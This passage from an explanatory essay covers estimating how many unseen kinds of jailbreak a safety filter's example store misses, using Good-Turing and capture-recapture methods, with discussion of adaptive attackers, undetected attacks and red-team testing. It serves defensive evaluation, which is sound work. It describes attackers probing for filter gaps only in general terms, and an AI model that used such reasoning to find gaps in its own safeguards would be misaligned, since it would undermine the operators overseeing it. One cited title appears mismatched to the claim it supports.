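For a safety filter, that is a reason not to hire two similar red teams. A red team and users who report harmful answers, for instance, would probably miss fewer of the same attacks. An operator could also plant attacks of known kinds in the traffic and check whether the method correctly estimates how many were planted. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that Briand and colleagues did something similar with documents, putting known defects back in before inspectors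 looked for them.

Capture-recapture has rarely been applied to anything close to example stores. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint that used it to estimate how complete a language model's security audits of web applications were. Mordido and Meinel (2020), in *Mark-Evaluate*, applied several capture-recapture estimators to text embeddings. They drew a sphere around each text, reaching to one of its nearest neighbours, and counted a text as captured if it lay inside a sphere. This could help an operator decide when two teams have found the same kind of attack. But Mordido and Meinel already knew how many texts they had, and did not try to count unseen kinds. They used the estimate's closeness to the known number to score how well computer-generated text resembled real text.

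### Attackers who look for what is missing

All of these estimates assume that future attacks will come from the same distribution as past ones, which is often false for a safety filter. An attacker who finds that familiar jailbreaks fail will look for one that the filter's examples don't cover. The 6% in the example is the chance that the next ordinary incident is of a new kind. If an attacker is deliberately searching for a new kind, the chance could be many times higher.

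The log also leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests. 400 reach the log, and the other 600 are of kinds that neither the filter nor anyone else notices. The missing mass estimated from the log is still 6%, but 62.4% of all harmful requests are of unseen kinds (the 600 plus 6% of the 400). Collecting more incidents the same way doesn't help, because the undetected kinds have no chance of entering the log.

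Böhme's results bear on the first part of this objection, because the fuzzer in that study, AFL, also changes its behaviour as it runs, favouring inputs that resemble earlier successes. In tests on six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing in total, the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran longer. These results may not carry over to attackers, who hide their successes and may choose methods precisely because the defender lacks them, whereas a fuzzer reports everything it finds and has no information about what its user has overlooked.

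The estimates remain useful for ordinary misuse, where people copy popular jailbreaks and give up if they fail. Piet and colleagues found that reusable jailbreaks changed slowly enough in 2023 for a detector to keep up by training on its own classifications. For this kind of misuse, an estimate from last month's log may therefore still be roughly right this month. A sudden rise in the share of attack kinds seen only once would be an early sign that the estimate is out of date.

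High estimates are also more trustworthy than low ones. If 160 of 400 incidents are the only ones of their kind, the missing mass is about 40%, and the collection is far from complete even if attackers never adapt and every attack reaches the log. Adaptation and undetected attacks would mostly make the true figure higher. An estimate of 1% might mean that the collection is nearly complete or that the operator keeps detecting the same kinds of attack.

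An operator can reduce the second problem by reviewing a random sample of all traffic, including requests that no filter flagged. This is slow when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 400 takes about 4 million reviews, or some 67,000 hours at a minute each. A guard model could do most of that reading, preferably one built differently from the filter so that the two don't miss the same requests. The review would also expose many harmless users' conversations to inspection.

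Only adaptive testing shows how the filter performs against people who search for gaps, because the testers search for gaps too. The operator should add the attacks they find to the store of known examples but keep them out of the log used for Good-Turing estimates. Testers are paid to find new kinds of attack, so including their finds in the log would add many kinds seen only once and make ordinary misuse look more varied than it is.
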